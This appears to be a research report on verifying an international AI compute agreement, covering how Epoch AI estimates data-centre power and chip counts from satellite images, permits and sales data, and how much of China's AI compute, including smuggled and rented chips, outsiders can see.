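- Cooling equipment, which usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row alongside the building.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid. American substations are open slabs with metal boxes and cables on top. In China a building often covers the equipment, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

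High-voltage lines also help researchers find large data centres. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre now gets its power through buried transmission lines. But aluminium smelters need similar lines, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre.

Epoch AI dates data centre construction using free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. These images are frequent but blurry, so to count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Ordinary satellite images do not show when the computers are switched on, so Epoch assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after workers finish the roof, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. For some sites it also has video or thermal images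 from drones, which help show when a data centre is running.

Permits provide some of the information that other sources lack. An American data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators. The application gives their number and capacity, and often includes blueprints and the owner's name. Operators often install enough generators to carry the whole site at peak load, so researchers can use the permit to estimate the site's power. This method is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites have much less backup. Local governments also differ in what they publish, and no permits are available for some sites.

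### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power the computers can draw. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch then calculates:

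IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the most that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The next step adds the electricity that the rest of the site needs, including the cooling itself:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE stands for power usage effectiveness. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. To get from power to chips, it uses:

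number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and networking)

The overhead covers ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. For Nvidia's GB200, a recent AI chip, it is about 1.74. The last step converts the chips to H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × peak speed of one chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, in operations per second. This is about twice the chip's speed with the more precise 16-bit numbers that developers long used for training. Epoch chose the 8-bit figure because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists double this 8-bit speed, but the chip can reach that only when it can skip half of the calculations, so Epoch halves the listed figure.

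Epoch often doesn't know which chips a building contains, so it goes by what the owner seems to have bought in the previous quarter. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre running by mid-2025 contains Nvidia B200s.

### The Stargate site in Abilene

OpenAI uses the large Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips. Epoch has six estimates of the total power each building needs, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some come from reports of the site's capacity and others from Epoch's own models of the cooling and chips. Epoch settled on 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy estimate.

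| Step | Calculation | Result for one building |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | chosen from six estimates | 147 MW |
| IT power | 147 MW ÷ 1.4 | 105 MW |
| Power per chip, with overhead | 1.2 kW × 1.74 | 2.09 kW |
| Chips | 105,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW | about 50,000 |
| Computing capacity | 50,000 × 2.53 | about 127,000 H100e |

The 2.53 is Epoch AI's rating for one GB200, from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Eight such buildings would have 1.02 million H100e, and Epoch lists the whole site at 1.019 million. Both numbers come from the same method, so the match is not independent confirmation. The lowest of the six estimates would have given 48,000 chips per building, and the highest 65,000.

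The type of chip matters even more. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts with overhead, so if the building used its 105 megawatts to run H100s, it would have about 72,000 H100e instead of 127,000, and its cooling equipment could look exactly the same. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power compared with Abilene's 824, but Epoch estimates it has 20 percent less computing capacity because it runs on Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips.

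### How accurate are the estimates?

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch has been able to check its estimates against the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and they were nearly perfect in both.

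In other cases, Epoch compared the model's predictions with less certain figures, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. The predictions came to between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. The errors were larger at first, and Epoch then tuned the model using the same data, so this range overstates the model's accuracy. A test on sites the model has never been adjusted to fit would be more informative.

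Overall, Epoch judges that 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it puts a site at 100 megawatts, the true figure should lie between about 71 and 140 megawatts four times out of five. That is accurate enough to track the industry's growth. But the extra 40 megawatts at the top of the range could power about 19,000 GB200s, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in two months at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. An operator could therefore leave a treaty-breaking cluster out of its declaration for a large site, and the declared total would still be consistent with Epoch's estimate.

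Analysts make larger mistakes when they misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error half as large might have looked plausible.

Some data centres have little on the outside that researchers can count. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover it. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. Someone cheating on an agreement might still use it, because avoiding attention could be worth the extra cost of a less efficient building.

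### How much of the world's compute has Epoch found?

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Those sites had about 15 percent of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents that chip companies had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

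The interval is wide partly because the total is uncertain. Epoch estimates the total from chip sales, then calculates the known sites' share. Those sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If the chips elsewhere do as much computing per watt, the database is missing about 18 gigawatts, with an interval of 4 to 37 gigawatts. Even 4 gigawatts could power more than 90 separate clusters of 30,000 H100s, each large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

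Most of the missing capacity is probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch has not yet catalogued. Epoch gives priority to the largest sites and, with some exceptions, includes only those that opened in 2024 or later. Sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute. But a verifier could not tell from the total alone which of the missing chips were in uncatalogued cloud data centres and which, if any, were in a secret one.

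The new database is still a large improvement on its predecessor, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, which listed more than 500 systems but covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity in March 2025. To build the earlier database, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025) searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer", used a language model to pick out the systems mentioned in the articles they found, and looked up the details by hand. They also drew on existing lists, to which owners submit their systems voluntarily. *GPU Clusters* included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs that Epoch knew of.

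Epoch has stopped recommending the older dataset, whose public version leaves out the names of Chinese systems. The dataset's main weakness for verification was that it relied heavily on what owners chose to announce. Cooling units are better evidence because a company has to install enough of them to keep its chips from overheating, whatever it tells the public.

### Counting chips through company accounts

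Researchers can also estimate the number of chips from financial records. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among the types of chip on sale, using comments from Nvidia's earnings announcements, and then divides each share by an estimated price per chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that, outside China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. The Blackwell estimate was about 15 percent too low, even for the company that discloses the most. For Huawei, Epoch has to combine estimates by outside analysts. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* span roughly a factor of two.

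A total for chips sold lets a verifier run a check similar to the IAEA's on nuclear material. If 10 million chips left the factories and inspectors can account for 9 million, the other million are unsold, retired, in transit or hidden. This method would work well with exact records, but with an error of this size in the total, inspectors could not detect a missing cluster of 30,000 chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* breaks down the chips by company. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That should make a treaty easier to verify, because a few large companies could account for most of the chips. However, Epoch's figures leave out chips smuggled into China, which would be among the most likely to end up in a secret cluster. The figures also do not show where a company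 keeps its chips, and many American companies have data centres abroad.

These datasets partly depend on each other. Epoch uses its figures on chip owners to guess which chips are in a building, but some of those figures, particularly for xAI and Amazon, come from its analysis of buildings. Epoch says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the ownership figures that don't come from that analysis. Anyone citing two of its datasets as separate evidence in a dispute would have to check that the figures from one were not derived from the other.

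Epoch also keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI models, with estimates of training compute. It comes closest to recording what a compute treaty would limit, but Epoch can list only the models it knows about. Epoch's summary of its data lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. This entry may be out of date, since the same summary lists New Carlisle as the largest data centre.

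### Checking company announcements in Ajman and Memphis

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, tested what images can add to the public record. The federation is a research group with long experience of monitoring nuclear weapons. A trained imagery analyst examined two data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis. The analyst had previously worked on Epoch's database, so the study is not an outside test of Epoch's method.

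In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirmed this, showing disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, and the steel frame seemed to be nearing completion only in late August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

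The schedule slipped too. Khazna first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after the announcement, although data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. By April 2025 it had moved the date for the initial phase to December 2026. A verifier who relied on the first announcement would have counted 100 megawatts of computing power more than a year too early.

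Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate, while a state breaking a treaty would want to understate what it had. The images could expose either, since they show how much of the building exists. They would help less once the building was finished, because the outside of a working data centre changes little. According to the federation's study, ordinary satellite images are therefore better for tracking construction than operation.

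The Memphis site was xAI's original Colossus, the predecessor to Colossus 2. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations there, 8 and 150 megawatts. An image from October 2025 showed another substation about as big as the larger one, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This was broadly right, but it was not a blind test, because the utility had announced the extra 150 megawatts in May. Epoch's estimates for the whole site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which included the published 300 but was too wide to rule out a much larger or smaller site.

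The best evidence from Memphis concerned gas turbines. According to the federation, xAI had permission to install 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it won approval for 15 permanent ones. The October satellite image showed 12. The case has most of what a treaty would need, including a legal limit, objects that outsiders can count, and a violator that backed down. However, the aerial photographs were taken from a plane, and a foreign government would probably have had to use a satellite. The federation thinks the turbines could also have been counted in satellite images. A limit on FLOP would also be harder to check than a limit on turbines.

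### Can satellite images count chips?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of compute. It is hard to tell from an image how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they use. But both also worked on *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published a few months later, which counts compute from public evidence.

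In its reply, the federation concedes that satellite images cannot show the chips inside a building. It argues that they still provide independent evidence of construction and visible equipment, and allow a rough estimate of capacity. Images taken during construction may also show how many rows of computer racks a building will hold.

The Abilene calculation suggests that Heim and Pilz are right about chip type and too pessimistic about power. Epoch can roughly estimate power from cooling equipment, but it must know or assume the chip type to estimate the number of chips. Images can still rule out some declarations. If an operator declared 10,000 GB200s in one of the Abilene buildings, the chips would need 21 megawatts, so cooling for 105 megawatts would be difficult to explain. If it declared 40,000, they would need 84 megawatts, which is within Epoch's margin of error.

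Finding sites that nobody has mentioned is harder. The federation's study warns that identifying even very large data centres from scratch may not be feasible, because many have generic buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites of at least 10 megawatts, but researchers would still have to distinguish a suspicious site from many legitimate ones of that size. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Clouds block ordinary images, and a new high-resolution one can cost several thousand dollars, so searching a whole country this way would be slow and expensive.

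Baker and colleagues think satellite images would help most alongside inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest asking suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment what they have sold and to whom. This could help reveal a secret site in an ordinary-looking building, because it would still need large cooling units that someone has to manufacture.

Thermal images from satellites could also reveal whether a site is running. SatVu, a company that sells them, published a 3.5-metre resolution image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed activity in near real time. The data centre belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and an analyst could not have told from the heat alone that the site was not running AI.

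### Who is using the chips, and for what?

Even a perfect count of the chips in a building would not show who was using them. Cloud companies rent computing power to AI developers under contracts that are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site there has the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips, but it lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five American developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

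| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch's estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity. As a check, Epoch made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the first estimate. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put its rival's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing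 in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but Epoch cannot tell which.

Together the five developers used about 6 million H100e, less than half of the roughly 15 million that chip companies had delivered by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reached the same broad conclusion in May 2026. Companies use much of the remaining compute to select advertisements, improve search results or serve other cloud customers, so a hall full of AI chips is weak evidence that anyone is training a frontier model there.

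Even if outside researchers knew who was using the compute, they still wouldn't know what it was being used for. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about equally between research and serving customers. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Outsiders can sometimes infer a model's abilities from what it does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments could estimate the abilities of a rival's models by testing the publicly available ones or looking for signs of widespread automation. It warns that two important uses, cyber operations and further AI development, could go unnoticed. If all of Abilene's chips were used for a single training run, they could pass 10^26 FLOP in about three days, but a photograph of the chillers outside would not reveal the run.

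## How much of the AI built outside the West can be seen?

Most of the sites Epoch AI has measured are in the United States, but a treaty would depend just as much on what outsiders can see in China. Export controls give companies there a reason to say little about their chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who chart Epoch's data on AI clusters, treat its Chinese figures as a lower bound. They leave China out of their chart of planned capacity because they have too little information.

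### Four ways to get chips

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), Aqib Zakaria tried to add up all the AI chips that Chinese organisations can use. The total came to 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The article appeared in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 0.46 million | 0.40 to 0.57 million | Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia and AMD sales |
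| Made in China | 0.90 million | 0.56 to 1.10 million | Epoch's data on Huawei; sales estimates for nine smaller companies |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 0.19 to 1.35 million | press reports, an indictment and a simulation |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60 to 1.80 million | known projects, tender documents and a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Most of the chips China bought legally were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but an H20 has only 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so they add 224,000 H100 equivalents.

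Huawei made about 700,000 of the 900,000 H100e produced in China. These figures use the chips' rated speeds. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips perform below their ratings in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

A single news story can change the smuggling estimate. When American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, Zakaria raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were the newest and fastest models than Zakaria does. It also has to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

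Rented compute is the largest part and, in Zakaria's view, the least certain. The estimate starts from clusters abroad that serve Chinese companies, chiefly one in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Zakaria then added ranges for other projects in Asia, America and Europe, and applied a guessed multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. In relative terms, however, the interval for smuggling is wider, since its upper end is seven times its lower end, compared with three times for rentals.

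The interval for the total is also odd because its ends are, within rounding, the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends. Four independent errors would rarely all be in the same direction, so a true 90 percent interval should be narrower, unless the intervals for the parts are themselves too narrow.

### A second estimate, from demand

Nick Corvino worked out how many chips China's AI services and training runs would need, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* (2026). Corvino and Zakaria compared results only after both had finished.

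| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that serve users | 237,000 running continuously ÷ 55 percent in use | 431,000 |
| Chips for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 usable hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum number installed | sum of the two | about 558,000 |
| All of China's chips | 558,000 ÷ 20 percent at work at any moment | 2.8 million |

The figure of 2,336 hours is based on training chips running for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation. The last step multiplies the result by five to allow for chips that are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Corvino thinks 10 to 30 percent of chips could plausibly be in use, which would give a total of 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

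Corvino's range is so wide that Zakaria's total falling in the middle of it is weak confirmation. The two totals may also measure different things. Corvino's last step scales up to every chip China has bought, but more than a third of the chips in Zakaria's total belong to foreign companies that rent them out. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million, at the bottom of Corvino's range.

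Both estimates are already old. The Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027 (Avdeev, 2026, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ["China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"], relaying a South China Morning Post story). Some chips could also enter the count very quickly. Reuters reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval for shipment to the mainland (Crawford, 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*). An H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so this stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100e, more than all the legal purchases in Zakaria's count.

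### Why another count gives 5 percent

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e is about 14 percent of the 20 million that Epoch estimated for the whole world. Most of the difference comes from what each count includes. Epoch counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought openly, but leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers.

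Zakaria's figures can be regrouped to show this.

| What the count includes | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6 percent |
| The same, plus smuggled chips and other Chinese makers' chips | 1.82 million | 9 percent |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14 percent |

The top row nearly matches Epoch's 5 percent, but Zakaria took those numbers largely from Epoch, so the match is not independent confirmation. The middle row can be compared with Epoch's estimate of where chips ended up, which is based on customs records and data on domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts about 10 percent in China and 72 percent in the United States since 2022. So the published shares are mostly consistent once it is clear whether they describe chips that Chinese companies openly own, chips in China or chips that Chinese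 companies can use. A treaty would have to specify which of these it limits.

Customs records can also be cross-checked, because two governments record the same shipment. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China's own statistics show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The mismatch does not show what the shipments contained.

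The middle row can be compared with one official total, which put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. It comes from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out. If officials count 16-bit operations, that would be about 1.6 million H100e, reasonably close to the row's 1.82 million. However, the official total is twice the industry ministry's figure for June 2025, so the two agencies may be using different definitions.

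### Measuring Huawei's site at Horinger

National totals do not show which sites to inspect. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) tests whether outsiders can measure a single large Chinese site. It applies the method Epoch uses in America, which estimates power from the cooling equipment, to Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Huawei says in its own documents that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. The northern buildings have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. That left four finished buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

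The researchers decided which buildings were running by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear when a fan is turning because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the dates.

| Date | Evidence | Total running at the site |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | fans turning at building 1 | 42 MW; 19,000 H100e |
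| May 2026 | fans turning and cars parked at building 4 | 87 MW; 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | fans turning at building 5 | 170 MW; 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (forecast) | local government notice that building 2 is complete | 216 MW; 104,000 H100e |

The four buildings have cooling for 286 megawatts, but Epoch expects them to use only 216 because it assumes some racks are empty. Horinger's wider data centre zone reports that about 76 percent of its racks are occupied, and 76 percent of 286 is 217. Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the zone's average.

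Cottier and Bye then inferred which chips were inside from Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips take four months to go from sale to use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each worth roughly 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. The estimated total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This would mean Horinger had received 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold. That share is plausible, but it relies on the same sales estimates used to infer the chip types.

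If the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak speed, 81,000 H100e could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about five weeks. The run would take more than 11 weeks at the low end of the interval and about three at the high end.

Even that interval assumes Huawei filled the buildings with its own chips. That assumption is safe for Huawei, but much less so for a company that buys chips wherever it can. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia GB200s, the site would have about 206,000 H100e.

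A large Chinese site can be measured from outside, as Horinger was, when it has visible cooling equipment and nobody is hiding it. The method also needed information from Chinese documents, including the occupancy figure and the notice about building 2. The dates are approximate, and Epoch's timeline has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, which is long enough for several large training runs.

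### How much has Epoch located?

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. One is the data centre company VNET's site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. The other is Huawei's campus in Wuhu. If each has about as much compute as Horinger, the three together have around 240,000 H100e.

The Institute for Progress's figures put about 3.6 million H100e inside China, after subtracting the 1 million it thinks Chinese companies rent abroad. The three sites would account for 7 percent of that, while Epoch's database covers an estimated 46 percent of AI compute worldwide. The 7 percent is a minimum because it leaves out smaller Chinese sites. But to reach 46 percent in China, Epoch would need to locate about 1.7 million H100e, or 20 sites the size of Horinger. Epoch found only three sites, so most of China's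 compute is probably in smaller data centres or in large ones it has not yet identified.

Epoch's older cluster dataset allows a rougher calculation for other regions. *Compute Power by Geography*, an unsigned tally by Visuals for Humans of the dataset's 482 clusters with a known location and speed, put 77.6 percent of their capacity in the United States, 10.8 percent in China and 11.6 percent in all other countries combined. The last column below scales these shares by the dataset's coverage of 10 to 20 percent of world capacity.

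| Region | Share of located capacity | Rough share of world capacity that Epoch had located there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.6 percent | 8 to 16 percent |
| China | 10.8 percent | 1 to 2 percent |
| All other countries | 11.6 percent | 1 to 2 percent |

Epoch had located at most about 2 percent of the world's AI compute in the Gulf, India and South-East Asia combined, and probably much less, because the 2 percent in the table's bottom row also includes Europe, Japan and everywhere else. Epoch's customs estimate implies that about 18 percent of the compute has ended up outside the United States and China. The Ajman study showed that researchers can follow construction in the Gulf from satellite images once they know where to look, so the gap is not necessarily due to secrecy.

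### Why Epoch hid the names of Chinese clusters

Epoch AI left the names of Chinese systems out of the public version of its cluster dataset and rounded their values to one significant figure. Its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that Chinese organisations had reportedly become less open after American think tanks drew attention to what they published. Epoch wanted to protect its sources and make owners less likely to delete information. It may give trusted researchers the full data on request.

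Leaving clusters unnamed seems a reasonable choice for a research group, but it makes the entries much less useful as evidence. A verifier cannot match an unnamed cluster to a building in a satellite image, a company in China's model registry or an entry in another database. Outsiders also cannot check whether two entries describe the same cluster.

Rounding also hides growth. A cluster listed as 100,000 chips could have from 95,000 to just under 150,000. Its owner could add 30,000 H100s, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run, without changing the entry. With a longer list, some rounding errors would cancel in the total, but a treaty inspector would care about individual sites.

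Epoch estimated that even the full dataset covered only about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In the same documentation, Epoch estimated that the dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of China's total computing capacity from 2020 to 2024, using a figure for that total from the market research firm IDC. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the dataset covered a much larger share of other chips or IDC's total was too low.

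The newer data centre database, which relies less on owners' announcements, publicly names Horinger, Wuhu and the VNET site. But publishing exact locations and methods could help other operators work out what to cover up.

### What Chinese developers publish about training

DeepSeek has published more about its V3 model than the leading American companies publish about their flagships. It disclosed the parameter and token counts behind the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and, as ChinaTalk notes, that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China.

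A verifier can check one disclosure against the other. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours gives 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, about a third of the H800's peak 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large training run. But both numbers came from DeepSeek. Corvino multiplied the chip-hours by 1.5, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to understate their compute while American officials are scrutinising their chip supply. With that adjustment, the chips would have run at 22 percent of their peak speed, which is low but possible, so a verifier cannot tell from this check whether Corvino is right.

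The chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for training V3 equal about 2,000 chips running for two months. Those chips and their servers would draw roughly 3 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites become reliable. Without DeepSeek's paper, outsiders would have had little chance of measuring the training run.

Developers say less about which chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the training hardware in the documentation of at least 40 percent of the leading models it examined. Zhipu was the only notable developer whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. According to many reports, DeepSeek has also trained on Ascend chips, but it has not said so in its technical reports or model cards. Some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements.

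American companies are not especially open either. Epoch lists training hardware for only 38 percent of the notable closed models in its database (those whose developers do not release the model itself), and Hugging Face notes that even fewer developers will have reported it directly. Chinese developers that release their models often have to describe the architecture so that others can run them, which gives outsiders the parameter count, one of the two inputs to the 6 × P × D formula. American companies keep their best models closed, but investors, regulators and journalists obtain more information about their spending and buildings than about those of Chinese developers.

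In China such details sometimes come out through leaks. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours privately answering investors' questions, and someone leaked a transcript that covered the company's computing infrastructure. Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused its next round of fundraising and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. Investors may hear less next time. Share listings could be a steadier source, since ChinaTalk expects several Chinese chipmakers to go public and disclose more about their sales in prospectuses.

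### Rented chips count for three countries at once

Suppose a company in Beijing rents 30,000 H100s in Johor from an American cloud provider. A count by location assigns the chips to Malaysia. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company, so its ownership data assign them to the United States. Zakaria's count assigns them to China. Anyone who combines national figures from different sources could count these chips twice or miss them.

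The omission is a bigger problem for a treaty. If the United States and China each declared every large cluster on its own territory, neither declaration would include the cluster in Johor, which the company in Beijing could use for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Satellite images would not show who was renting the chips.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, citing latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader of the article objected that the delay between China and a foreign data centre should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were probably a bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about latency, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other, and a delay of a fraction of a second in an engineer's commands matters little. Combining a million chips scattered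 over several countries into one run would be hard, but a single large cluster would be enough to break a compute limit.

Rentals are also growing faster than the rest of China's supply. The Institute for Progress expects them to rise from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to Avdeev. That would raise their share of the compute available to China from 22 percent to about 32 percent.

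A count by user would solve the problem in principle, but it needs the cloud companies' customer records. For *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Zakaria asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Zakaria knows of no provider that gives the figure to the US government either. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed rules that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and Zakaria argues that the government needs a similar requirement before anyone can produce a reliable number. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), a US agency has since begun mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

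American rules would reach American cloud companies most easily, but a Chinese company could also rent from a Malaysian or Emirati provider, or build its own data centre in either country. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore need to put the duty to declare on whoever trains the model, wherever the chips are. Checking those declarations would require help from the countries that host the chips.

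## Do the sources survive a change of government?

For less than 15 months, companies in the United States were legally required to report large training runs and computing clusters to the federal government. President Joe Biden created the requirement by executive order on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In the same order, Biden had also directed officials to draft rules on foreign cloud customers, similar to the rules Zakaria now wants.

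### What the 2023 order collected

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) set initial thresholds, which the Commerce Department could change.

| Trigger | Starting threshold | What the government would learn |
|---|---|---|
| developing a model, or planning to | 10^26 operations; 10^23 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | current and planned training, who holds the finished model, security measures, results of safety tests |
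| owning or acquiring a cluster | peak speed of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre | location and total computing power |
| a foreign customer training a model on an American cloud service | 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size above | who the customer is, and that the run exists |

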